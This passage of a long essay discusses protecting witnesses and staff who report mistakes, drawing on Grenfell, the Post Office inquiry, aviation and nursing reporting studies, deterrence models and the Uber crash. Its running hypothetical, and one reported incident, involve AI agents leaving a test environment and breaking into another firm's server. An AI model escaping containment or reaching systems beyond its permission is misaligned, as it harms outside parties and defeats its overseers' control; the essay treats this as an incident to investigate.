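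On 30 September 2026, the police said they had sent prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 companies and organisations. The Standard's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* reports that the police had gathered 165 million electronic files and taken 14,700 statements. The undertaking did not stop them from building a case. Prosecutors have promised to decide on charges by June 2027, and only a trial would show whether a defendant can use the undertaking to their advantage. LBC's *More than 50 people and 20 firms could face charges* quotes Grenfell United as saying that the families had "waited long enough".

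### When an inquiry can do without the promise

The public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon computer system refused to ask for such an undertaking. The Post Office had used Horizon's faulty accounts to prosecute many people who ran its branches. Gareth Jenkins, an engineer at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, at first declined to answer 37 of the inquiry's written questions because his answers might incriminate him, and his lawyers twice asked for protection.

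The chair, Sir Wyn Williams, refused in 2022 and again in 2023. In the second ruling, *In the matter of an undertaking from the Attorney General* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2023), he considered whether the inquiry needed the undertaking to do its job. He accepted that Jenkins might provide important evidence, but thought that documents and other witnesses could supply its main points. In the 2022 round, the police had argued that any undertaking should not cover derivative use (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2022).

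After the first refusal, Jenkins submitted a statement that he said answered the remaining questions. His decision suggests that investigators should find out what they can learn without promising protection before they offer it, although one case doesn't prove that other witnesses will talk without it. At the AI company, investigators would collect the logs and messages first. They might then need to protect only the team lead's explanation of why the check seemed pointless, or the executive's account of an unrecorded conversation about the deadline.

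### An accident investigator for AI

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the NTSB. He wanted independent experts to review plans for new systems, monitor systems in use, and examine disasters. A board with all these tasks might have to investigate an accident involving a system it had reviewed itself. The US Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s to avoid such conflicts.

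METR, which wants independent investigations of serious AI incidents, looked into the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. An invited investigator can judge independently, but it depends on the company for access and has no legal power to protect anyone who talks to it.

The United States has already tried a board of this kind for computer security. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, also with the NTSB in mind. The board could not compel anyone to testify, so it relied on companies to cooperate. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were reviewing Chinese break-ins at US telephone companies. An AI board set up by Congress would be harder to stop halfway through an investigation.

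Such a law would need the provisions that aviation already has, including a sole purpose of prevention, protection for statements and a court to apply the balancing test, as well as provisions for problems that aviation mostly doesn't have. An airliner crash is public, but an AI company may be the only one to know that its agents left a test environment, so the law would have to require companies to report such events. Investigators would need the power to preserve logs within days, before the company routinely deletes them. The protection for statements would also have to bind employers, since an engineer at an AI company is usually more afraid of being fired than of going to prison.

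### What a company could promise its own staff

A company can set up part of this arrangement without waiting for a law. It could appoint an outside reviewer who takes statements after an incident, keeps the notes and gives managers only a report without names. It could promise in writing not to use what people tell the reviewer to discipline them, except for deliberate harm or lying. Managers could still run a separate disciplinary process, but they would have to use other evidence.

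In the invented case, the reviewer might report that staff distrusted the check and believed the deadline couldn't be moved. Managers could fix both problems without learning who had said so. But with only three people involved, managers could probably guess, so the promise has to protect staff from discipline as well as keep their names confidential.

Aviation companies can offer their staff more protection from punishment than AI companies can, because the regulator takes part. Under the FAA's *AC 120-66C*, the agency forgoes enforcement when an organisation detects, discloses and promptly corrects its own violations. A US AI company has no single regulator that could make it a comparable offer on behalf of everyone who might take action against it.

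### Why the promise may fail in court

The company's promise binds only the company, so a prosecutor, a regulator or the firm whose server the agents reached may still be able to demand the reviewer's notes. American courts generally do not let a private confidentiality agreement override a valid subpoena, which is a legal order to produce evidence.

In 1990, a Canadian public inquiry into an Air Ontario crash faced a similar dispute. Five pilots had given information to a Captain Stewart. The airline and the pilots' union were willing to let him describe what he had learned, but strenuously objected to his naming the pilots or to the inquiry calling them as witnesses (Government of Canada, 1992). The commissioner had to hear lengthy legal argument over an assurance that a statute would have made much clearer.

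A company might ask its lawyers to conduct the interviews, because American law protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that this privilege can cover employees' conversations with a company's lawyers, but doesn't protect the underlying facts. The engineer may still have to testify about seeing the open connection, even if the lawyers' notes stay confidential. And because the client is the company, it can give up the privilege without asking the engineer. It may want to if the Justice Department is offering leniency to companies that disclose the facts about individuals.

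Under *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), prosecutors in the United States cannot use statements that a government employer obtained by threatening an employee with dismissal. Private employees generally have no such protection, because the threat does not come from the state.

If the company breaks its promise and dismisses the engineer, the engineer may be able to sue. But a court can usually award only money, long after the statement has become known. Many American employees can also be dismissed without a stated reason. The company can't solve the problem by destroying the reviewer's notes, since that may be a crime once it expects an investigation or a lawsuit.

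A careful company would therefore tell the engineer what it cannot promise. It could say, "We will not discipline you for what you tell the reviewer, but a court may order us to hand it over." The engineer may then want to speak to a lawyer first, and the company could offer to pay for one.

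## Whether fear of punishment reduces reporting

Promises of protection are worth making only if fear of punishment stops people from reporting. Allspaw, Marx and the Columbia board all assumed that it does. This is plausible, but punishment can also push people to report, and most of the reforms researchers have studied changed several things at once.

### A model of the decision to report

Suppose an employee knows about a mistake they have made and nobody else has noticed it. If they stay silent, others may still find it, with probability q, and the employee then pays a penalty F. If they report it, they pay a penalty f, and the company fixes the problem, which is worth b to them. On average silence costs them qF, while reporting costs them f − b. They do better by reporting when

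f < qF + b

Suppose others have a one in five chance of finding the mistake (q = 0.2), the penalty for being found out is 100 (F = 100), and a fix is worth 5 (b = 5). Then qF + b is 25, so the employee reports only if the penalty for reporting is below 25. A company that wants to hear about the mistake has to reduce the penalty by more than three quarters for people who report it.

Some employers punish a mistake in the same way however they learn of it, so that f equals F. With the same values for q and b, the costs are:

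| Penalty for the mistake | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting, less the value of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 20 | 95 |
| 200 | 40 | 195 |

Reporting is the better choice only when the penalty is below 6.25. Above that, each increase makes silence more attractive, because someone who reports bears the whole increase, while someone who stays silent bears a fifth of it on average. A manager who responds to hidden mistakes by doubling the penalty for mistakes therefore gives staff more reason to hide them.

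Harsher penalties have the opposite effect if they apply only to people who conceal a mistake. If the penalty for reporting stays at 30 while the penalty for being found out rises from 100 to 200, the threshold rises from 25 to 45 and the employee reports. Alaska Airlines had a policy like this, which the Global Aviation Information Network reproduces. The airline generally did not discipline employees who took part in an error investigation, even if they had broken standard procedures, but it could discipline them for reporting late or withholding critical information. It also kept the right to discipline a "series of errors" that showed a general lack of care, and defined a series as more than one. An employee therefore had more to fear from reporting a second mistake than a first.

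Employees also have to guess the penalty for reporting, partly from what happens to colleagues. Suppose an engineer expects a warning, which they count as 10, and then sees the company dismiss someone who had reported a mistake. If the engineer now expects a one in five chance of dismissal, which they count as 100, and a warning otherwise, the expected penalty rises to 28. That is above the threshold of 25, so the engineer stays silent even though nobody has punished them. This chilling effect is one reason OpenAI's disputed dismissals in 2026 could matter to staff who kept their jobs.

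### The engineer on Friday and on Monday

In the invented case, the engineer saw the open network connection on Thursday and said nothing. Suppose they realise on Friday that they should have spoken up. The system log shows that they opened the settings page, but people rarely read that log unless something goes wrong, so q is 0.2. If the company would dismiss the engineer whether they reported the connection or were found out, they would do much better to stay silent. If reporting would bring only a warning worth 10, they report the connection on Friday, and the company can close it before the agents find it.

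By Monday the agents have broken into another firm and investigators are reading every log. They now have perhaps a 95 percent chance of finding the visit to the settings page, which raises the threshold to 100. The engineer may as well admit the visit even if the penalty is severe. But the log can't show whether the engineer thought the connection was deliberate or kept quiet to avoid delaying the release. If there is only a 2 percent chance that anyone could prove the engineer kept quiet to avoid a delay, the threshold for admitting it is 7. In this model, then, a frightened engineer will admit what the log already shows but withhold the reason, which is what the investigators most need.

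The model leaves out conscience, loyalty and the discomfort of lying, except where b includes them. It still helps interpret the evidence, because it shows that reports can increase for several reasons. A reform may lower the penalty for reporting, but it may also raise the penalty for silence, make discovery more likely, or persuade people that a report will get something fixed.

### Denmark's 2001 law

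In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television what stopped controllers from reporting. Pilots in Denmark were already filing reports, but the press could ask to see them and prosecutors could use them. Parliament changed the law, and the new system began in August 2001. ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to an international conference, describes the system's three main terms: people had to report by law, the authorities could not legally disclose a report, and no one could be prosecuted on the basis of what they had reported.

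According to the Global Aviation Information Network, the immunity applied only to people who reported within 72 hours, and it did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse.

Reports from pilots rose by more than 75 percent. In the year before the new system, controllers filed 15 reports, all of them about losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In the system's first year, they reported 40 to 50 of these, about three times as many. Controllers filed 980 reports in total that year, but most of the others described kinds of events that they had not previously reported at all.

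A threefold increase is still large. Danish airspace is very unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year, so controllers had almost certainly been leaving some of these events unreported. The reports also revealed many situations that could have put an aircraft or a vehicle on a runway at the wrong time, and the authorities and the air traffic service acted on them.

The Danish figures support the whole package of changes, but they can't separate the effect of removing the fear of punishment from the effects of the other changes. The law also made silence an offence, which raises F in the model. The air traffic service wrote to every controller and held briefings, at which controllers raised their doubts about confidentiality. It set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, let controllers report from any computer with access to the system, and told each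 controller what its analysis had found. These changes made reporting easier and gave controllers more reason to think it would achieve something.

### Whether more reports mean more safety

Britain's main air traffic service, NATS, already had a policy of not punishing honest error when it added a voluntary reporting scheme in 2003. According to *Keys to Safety Culture* (Werfelman and Paylor, 2007), reports per 100,000 aircraft movements rose by 10 percent between 2005 and 2006, while the number of serious incidents stayed about the same. The head of safety performance said that the reports helped NATS "detect the incidents we haven't yet had". He may have been right, since serious incidents are rare and one year is a short time to see a fall, but the numbers are also consistent with the extra reports having made no difference to safety.

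The same article describes a very different situation in the United States, where air traffic controllers and other staff could call a confidential hotline. The hotline received at most three reports a week, although the service had more than 14,600 controllers. A union official said controllers were afraid of being disciplined if they raised safety problems. Managers replied that staff usually took their concerns to a supervisor first. The controllers were also in a bitter dispute over their contract. In a survey of the service's employees, only 9.3 percent said they trusted the agency's management, so few were likely to rely on a promise of confidentiality.

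Researchers have struggled to find the effect of reporting on safety even with much more data. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare, 2007) cites a review of 58 studies of safety measures in several industries. The reviewers could hardly demonstrate any effect on what the organisations learned, because so many other things had changed at the same time.

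### Confessing without explaining

Dekker and Laursen followed one organisation for two years as it stopped punishing people for incidents. The organisation, which asked to remain anonymous, had 1,400 employees, including 400 operators who worked directly with a process in which errors could be dangerous.

For about the first six months, an operator involved in an incident had to report it to their line manager, who usually responded with a reminder, some coaching or retraining. Punishment could be harsher, and one memo recorded that the organisation had dismissed a trainee. The organisation then set up a safety staff of operators. People could report to these colleagues instead, and nobody outside the safety staff could connect them with the incident. The researchers interviewed operators and others before and after the change, and read the organisation's incident reports.

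Reports increased after the change, although the article doesn't give the counts. They also became more detailed. Earlier reports tended to conclude that an operator should have paid more attention, while later ones tried to explain why the operator's actions had made sense at the time.

More surprisingly, operators said in interviews that under the old system they had been quite willing to confess errors to their managers. They knew that others would probably discover and report the incident anyway, with worse consequences, so they admitted the error quickly and said as little as possible about it. The manager could then close the case. One operator recalled, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place," and said that the manager had encouraged this by assuming a single cause.

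This fits the model's prediction for the engineer on Monday. When discovery is likely, fear of punishment can lead people to report many mistakes but explain very little about them. A company that measured its openness by the number of reports would have thought the old system worked well.

Operators told the researchers they had become more willing to report chiefly because they felt they could "make a difference". Most didn't put the lack of punishment first. They also valued being interviewed by a colleague who understood the job and being able to comment on the report before the organisation published it. In the model, the reform had raised b as well as lowering f.

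The study had no comparison group, and the researchers worked closely with the new safety staff whose results they were judging. Dekker was already a prominent critic of punishment. Operators may also have said they wanted to help rather than admit they had been afraid. But the finding that people confessed readily under the old system doesn't fit a simple argument against punishment, so the researchers probably didn't find it just because they were looking for it.

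### Why better hospital wards can have more known errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that the rate of detected drug errors was higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors.

Her explanation is that the detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. If willingness to report varies a lot between units, a ward where nurses talk openly about errors can look more dangerous than one where they hide them. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that managers in the more punitive units tended to wear business suits, and that a nurse who had made an error said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". It also reports that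 managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with the staff. Such differences can exist between wards of the same hospital, so a hospital-wide policy may not change them.

The study covered only eight units, so other explanations are possible. Well-liked managers might run wards with sicker patients who need more drugs, which would give nurses more chances to make errors. Staff might also like a lax manager. Edmondson's explanation is reasonable, but the study is better evidence against ranking wards by error counts than for any particular estimate of the effect of fear.

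Researchers can avoid the problem by counting errors without relying on anyone's willingness to report them. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites two earlier studies that did so. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, independent reviewers found 1,000 medication errors for every one that staff had reported. In the other study, computerised monitoring found 81 harmful drug reactions for every one reported. If the first ratio is typical, reports could triple and staff would still be reporting only three errors in every thousand. Staff must have failed to notice many of the rest or thought them not worth reporting, and a promise of immunity won't change that.

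### What laboratory workers leave unreported

*Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (Vijayan, 2025) compares 15 laboratory workers who handled infectious agents with five people from commercial aviation. Most of the laboratory workers Vijayan interviewed had noticed what went wrong, but 12 of the 15 said that people used their organisation's reporting system only for serious incidents. Two said that their manager encouraged reporting, and one had no reporting system.

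The twelve described weighing up each incident before deciding whether to report it. In one laboratory, a worker who was not wearing safety goggles took vials of HIV out of a liquid nitrogen tank. The vials burst and some drops got into the worker's eyes. The worker needed medical attention, so b in the model was very large, but the worker hesitated even to tell a supervisor for fear of being scolded, and reported the incident only after a colleague had argued for some time.

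Besides dismissal, people feared complicated paperwork, looking clumsy, and the new rules that tended to follow a report. One supervisor who encouraged reporting said the team took two or three years to stop seeing it as negative. A company can promise not to discipline anyone and still leave most of these reasons not to report in place.

The aviation workers described a culture in which people report routinely, but they did not attribute this to leniency alone. One said that the aircraft's systems track everything, so "we might as well report it". Another thought that people were probably more afraid of not reporting, which is against the law, than of the consequences of a report. An air traffic controller with over 30 years' experience remembered that in the early 1990s, controllers who had a serious incident said nothing for 30 days, a practice they called the "30-day club". After that,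 the radar and voice tapes would be recycled, which in the model means that q fell almost to zero, and the controllers could talk about the incident safely.

The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and Vijayan recruited all 20 interviewees through her own network. She also asked the laboratory workers whether they were afraid to report, but asked the aviation workers how organisations could address the fear of blame. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons people stay silent, but we can't use them to estimate how common each reason is.

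### Nurses after the conviction of RaDonda Vaught

In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, overrode a medication cabinet and gave a 75-year-old patient the wrong drug. The patient, Charlene Murphey, died. Vaught promptly reported the error, as the hospital required. The hospital fired her eight days later, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and of abusing an impaired adult. She received three years' probation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught’s conviction?*

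The case suggested to other nurses that an honest report could lead to a criminal record, and many experts predicted that they would report less. In *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught*, Begley (2022), the head of a national association of nursing leaders, warned of a "chilling effect". The nursing researcher Linda Aiken called the case an "outlier" in The Hospitalist's *Why nurses are raging and quitting after the RaDonda Vaught verdict*, but still expected nurses to become less open about mistakes. ISMP (2022), a US institute that works to prevent medication errors, expected staff to hide their workarounds as well as their errors. Nurses who spoke to Fortune (2022) thought their colleagues would be much less likely to report even near misses. These are informed predictions rather than measurements, and most came from people who opposed the prosecution.

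Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, interviewed eight nurses at one hospital between May and July 2022. All eight thought that the publicity might affect how promptly nurses report errors. Some said that their own employers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they hadn't reported them. This is the worst case in the model, because they would have faced no penalty for staying silent. Fear also affected how some nurses said they worked. They would no longer accept a doctor's spoken order for a drug, even if waiting for a written one delayed the patient's care. The study can't show how many reports the verdict prevented, because it had only eight volunteers, who talked mainly about what nurses in general might do.

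Larger surveys show that fear was common before the verdict. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) cites a US survey of 191,977 respondents at 320 hospitals, all of whom answered before the trial. More than 45 percent felt that their mistakes were held against them, and more than 59 percent worried that their employer kept mistakes in their personnel file. A survey showing that half of all nurses fear punishment therefore wouldn't prove that the Vaught case had frightened them. Dekeseredy and colleagues cite a survey of nurses in Washington State after another widely reported fatal drug error. Half felt that an error would be held against them, and nearly a third were hesitant to report errors. The same caution applies here, because the first figure is close to what the national survey later found in ordinary times.

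Nurses elsewhere give similar answers. In *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, a survey at hospitals in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, between 50 and 60 percent agreed that they would rather not report an error than face blame, their manager's reaction or legal trouble. Sixty-one percent thought they could lose their registration or their job for reporting. AONL's *Nurses fearing retaliation don’t report medication errors, near misses* describes a review of 42 studies published between 1990 and 2023, which found that nurses' decisions about reporting depended mainly on how they expected superiors, colleagues and patients to react.

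These results are so consistent across countries and decades that it is hard to doubt that fear plays some part. But nearly all of them rely on what nurses say they would do, or on how they explain what they did. A nurse who didn't file a report because the form takes half an hour may blame a punitive manager instead, because that seems a more respectable reason.

Counts of actual reports are scarcer, and one set doesn't fit the predictions. Pennsylvania hospitals submitted more reports in 2023, the year after the verdict, and medication errors increased the most as a share of the total, according to the state's Patient Safety Authority. If fear had led nurses to hide drug errors, that share might have fallen. But most of 2022 also came after the verdict, so reports could have fallen that year and then recovered. Vaught's case was also in another state, and the Pennsylvania figures have no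 comparison group. They make a lasting nationwide collapse in reporting less likely, but they can't rule out a smaller effect or one closer to Nashville.

### Testimony after a serious failure

Nearly all of this evidence concerns routine reports, in which someone decides whether to tell the organisation about an error or near miss it might never discover. Denmark's immunity did not cover accidents, and neither does the waiver NASA's reporting system offers pilots. After a serious failure, investigators already know that something happened and want particular people to explain it. The penalties are larger, witnesses may have lawyers, and investigators can see when someone refuses to answer. People may also feel a stronger duty to talk when someone has been hurt. A finding that immunity triples routine reports is therefore weak evidence of what the team lead in the invented case would say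 to an investigator after the break-in.

The most direct evidence on whether fear of punishment reduces reporting comes from *What is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009), a master's thesis that Dekker supervised. Houtman, a former Dutch aviation police officer who later worked in air traffic control, drew on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires with pilots, controllers, police, judges and others. He found that pilots and controllers often talked freely to the police after an accident, without legal advice and even when they were incriminating themselves. Prosecution then became more likely, and they stopped talking openly about how and why the accident had happened.

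Some of the early openness came from ignorance of the law. Houtman gave a 28-year-old pilot a hypothetical case in which she collided with an aircraft she hadn't seen and the other crew died. She said she would tell the police everything, and was appalled to learn that they could arrest her for involuntary manslaughter based on what she told them. In the model, people know roughly what will happen to them if they confess, but she did not. To treat its staff fairly, a company should tell the engineer that a court may order it to hand over their statement, but the engineer may then say less.

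The thesis concludes that in some fields, heavier use of the criminal law goes with less willingness to report. The evidence is what people told a sympathetic interviewer, so it can't show how much testimony investigators lost. An aviation worker in Vijayan's study said that an air traffic organisation had investigated an incident internally and blamed nobody. Months later a prosecutor charged three of its staff, two of whom were convicted but given no sentence, and reporting "simply stopped". The worker was recalling events from decades earlier and wasn't sure of the details.

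The Grenfell and Post Office inquiries can't settle the question either, because nobody knows what their witnesses would have said on other terms.

### A study that would settle the matter

A convincing study would change the penalty for reporting and keep everything else the same. A hospital group with 80 wards could divide them into four groups by drawing lots:

- Staff on 20 wards get a written promise that nobody will be disciplined for an honest mistake they report.
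- Staff on 20 wards get a prompt answer to every report, saying what the hospital will change, but no promise.
- Staff on 20 wards get both.
- Staff on 20 wards carry on as before.

Every ward would have the same form and duty to report. Reviewers who didn't know which wards had the promise would count errors from patients' charts, and the researchers would work out what share of those errors staff had reported. If the share rose on the wards with only the promise, fear of punishment had been holding reports back. If it rose only where staff got answers, the operators in Dekker and Laursen's study were probably right about their motives. Researchers would also have to track harm to patients for several years to find out whether the extra reports made anyone safer.

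Researchers could also study changes in the law, which would be cheaper but provide weaker evidence. Dekeseredy and colleagues note that in March 2024 Kentucky gave healthcare workers immunity from prosecution for unintentional errors. Researchers could compare reporting in Kentucky's hospitals with reporting in neighbouring states. But prosecutors rarely charge nurses, and hospitals in Kentucky can still dismiss them. If reporting didn't change, that might only mean that nurses were more afraid of their employers than of prosecutors.

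An AI company could run a version of the hospital study on itself. It could plant harmless faults in its test environments, such as an open connection that leads only to a dummy server, and count how many its engineers report under different rules. Since the company would know how many faults it had planted, nobody would need to search for errors afterwards. It should tell staff about the practice in advance, or they may see it as a trap and trust the company less.

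Nobody can run such an experiment with real disasters. Researchers could instead review past inquiries and compare how often witnesses with and without protection volunteered facts that hurt their own position and that documents later confirmed. This comparison would still be rough, because inquiries tend to offer protection when witnesses have the most to fear.

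## Whether protection makes people careless or shields their leaders

Protection could do harm even if it brings in more reports. Employees who expect forgiveness may take more risks. And if a review faults nobody, the executives whose choices led to the mistake may never have to explain them. A company could have either problem without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### A penalty for confessing that keeps people careful

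Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how an authority can be lenient to people who confess without encouraging the offence. They start with a person who could gain by doing something harmful. As in the earlier reporting model, that person faces an average penalty of qF if they stay silent afterwards, so they commit the act only if they would gain more than qF.

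Suppose the authority now sets the penalty for confessing at exactly qF. This equals the average penalty for staying silent, so the act is worthwhile for the same people as before. But they now have no reason to hide it, and the authority can make sure they confess by setting the penalty slightly lower.

With the earlier values of q = 0.2 and F = 100, the penalty for confessing is 20. The table applies this to team leads who might secretly waive a required check to save time. It leaves out any benefit they get from having the problem fixed.

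| Penalty for reporting the waiver | Does the lead report it? | Gain that makes waiving worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Anything above 0 |
| 10 | Yes | More than 10 |
| 20 | Yes | More than 20 |
| 30 | No | More than 20 |

A complete amnesty weakens deterrence in this model, because a lead who gains 5 from waiving the check can waive it, report it and come out ahead. But raising the penalty for reporting leads from 20 to 30 deters no one else. Leads would rather stay silent and face an average loss of 20, so the higher penalty only loses the company their reports.

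Kaplow and Shavell add that the discount should shrink as the evidence grows. With the earlier figures, the right penalty for an engineer who admits to having seen the open connection rises from 20 on Friday to 95 on Monday.

If there is only a 2 percent chance that anyone could prove the engineer's reason for keeping quiet, the same formula gives a penalty of 2. The company could therefore promise not to use the engineer's explanation and lose almost no deterrence. This is a good argument for protecting what people say about their reasons while leaving managers free to use the logs.

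### How a workplace differs from the model

The result depends on people knowing their chances of being caught. A company would probably have to set one discount for everyone, based on a guess at the average chance. If the full penalty is 100, a lead who knows that nobody reads the waiver files may put the chance at 5 percent, which makes the expected penalty for silence 5, so a penalty of 20 for reporting is too high. Another lead, whose waiver is bound to come to light, can cut the penalty from 100 to 20 by reporting it. Kaplow and Shavell accept that some people will stay silent because they know discovery is unlikely, and that others misjudge the risk or don't realise they have done anything wrong.

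The model also assumes that people weigh up a harmful act before doing it. That fits the team lead, who chose to waive the check, but not an engineer who misread the settings page. The company therefore loses little deterrence by forgiving the engineer's error, at most the extra attention that some lawyers think a threat of punishment produces.

Finally, in the model the authority controls the penalty. A company has only a few crude penalties, such as a warning or dismissal, and cannot stop a court or a newspaper from adding to them. If reporting the waiver exposes the lead to a lawsuit that they count as a penalty of 50, even a full amnesty from the company won't make reporting worthwhile.

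The company also has a reason to go below 20. Kaplow and Shavell value confessions mainly because they save the authority the cost of investigating and spare people an uncertain punishment. They mention only in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill may help to limit the damage. For the AI company, early warning is the main benefit, since a report on Friday would have prevented the break-in. It might sensibly accept slightly more risk-taking in return for earlier warnings. How much risk-taking would increase depends on how strongly people respond to penalties, which we can't learn from the model.

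### Whether doctors take less care when lawsuits threaten them less

Many US states have limited the damages patients can win from doctors. If the fear of lawsuits keeps doctors careful, their patients' care should have worsened after these reforms.

Most studies have not found that protection makes people careless. Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed the research in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020) and concluded that greater liability was not associated with better care. Among 12 studies that used measures such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, seven found no association and five found one in some of their analyses.

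Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence. They concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduced some kinds of treatment without generally making patients worse off, which suggests that doctors had been providing some of that treatment only to protect themselves. They also warn that a study can miss an effect because its estimates are too imprecise. A hospital association supported the review with a grant, and hospitals benefit from limits on liability.

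The main evidence on the other side is *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). It compared hospitals in five states that introduced caps on malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals in other states, and found that preventable harm to patients was higher after the caps. We would expect this if weaker liability makes some doctors or hospitals less careful. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the study found no clear change in deaths after hospital treatment.

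*Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found some evidence that care improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher standard, but no sign that it declined when states relaxed the standard or capped damages. One possible explanation is that doctors learn better habits when the law requires more of them, and keep those habits when the threat of liability weakens.

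This evidence only partly tests what would happen without punishment. Most doctors carry insurance, so a cap mainly reduces what insurers pay, and doctors who are sued still face lost time, stress and damage to their reputations. The US military provides a sharper test because patients on active duty cannot sue the doctors who treat them on a base. Frakes and Gruber found that these patients had fewer diagnostic procedures, according to Courtemanche and Garuccio. In a separate study of births, Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that immunity affected several measures of how mothers and babies fared.

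Military doctors still answer to their superiors, though, and they meet the patients they might hurt. The team lead in the invented case will probably never meet anyone at the firm whose server the agents reached. The medical evidence suggests that somewhat milder penalties probably wouldn't make most professionals careless, but it is a poor guide to how people would behave if a company promised never to punish them for anything.

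### What happened when Mersey Care disciplined fewer people

Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust in the Liverpool area, changed its own disciplinary practices, which is closer to what an AI company might do. It had about 8,000 staff and an unusually high number of disciplinary cases. It first tried to make the process faster and better. When that didn't reduce the number of cases, it introduced what it called a "just and learning culture" in 2016.

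The approach draws on restorative justice. After an incident, managers ask who was hurt, what they need and whose job it is to meet those needs. The trust stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, and it brought those involved together to talk instead of investigating a suspected offender. It also began removing judgemental language from its policies and trained volunteers across its sites to explain and defend the approach.

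*Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, 2019) evaluated the change over nine days at the trust, using staff interviews, accounts, policies and personnel data. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units fell from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by 7 to 18 percent a year from 2014 to 2017. The researchers estimated that the programme was worth about £2.5 million, assuming that it accounted for half of the savings they found.

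Later figures are more dramatic. Northumbria University, which runs courses on the method with the trust, reports that disciplinary investigations fell by 85 percent and suspensions by 95 percent while the workforce more than doubled. But the trust had decided to suspend fewer people, so these numbers mostly reflect managers carrying out that decision. They don't measure whether staff were as careful as before.

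The increase in reports also doesn't show whether protection made staff careless. Kaur and colleagues treat it as a sign of trust because they assume the number of actual incidents stayed about the same. But careless staff would have caused more incidents and probably more reports. The period that Kaur and colleagues give for the increase also begins about two years before the programme.

The study had no comparison trust and did not measure harm to patients. The interviewees were mostly executives and managers, along with a staff representative, and the researchers acknowledge that interviewing front-line staff would have been valuable. Two of the five authors worked for the trust. One of them, Amanda Oates, was its director of workforce, a post that appears on the list of interviewees. Another author, Dekker, had argued against punishment for years. Mersey Care shows that a large employer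 can discipline far fewer people and keep running. To find out whether care suffered, someone would have to count errors from patients' records, as in the hospital experiment described earlier.

### The moral crumple zone

Leniency towards staff doesn't guarantee that the right people will be blamed when something serious happens. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame can fall on whoever was closest to the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. This can happen without anybody planning it.

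One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought the system had too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

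Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described wider problems at the plant but also said that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but she objects to judging their actions apart from those of the designers and managers. The designers had built a control room that misled the operators, and the managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

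We can use her idea to recognise scapegoating even when the accused person did make a mistake, by comparing their share of the blame with how much control they had.

### The Uber test car and its operator

Elish opens her article with a death in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

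According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, normal braking could not prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only lessen the impact, and relied on the operator to intervene. The company had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and collision warning.

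Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the crash. But it also called the distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had not adequately recognised this risk, supervised its operators or assessed the dangers of its tests, failings the Board attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

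Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The testing unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

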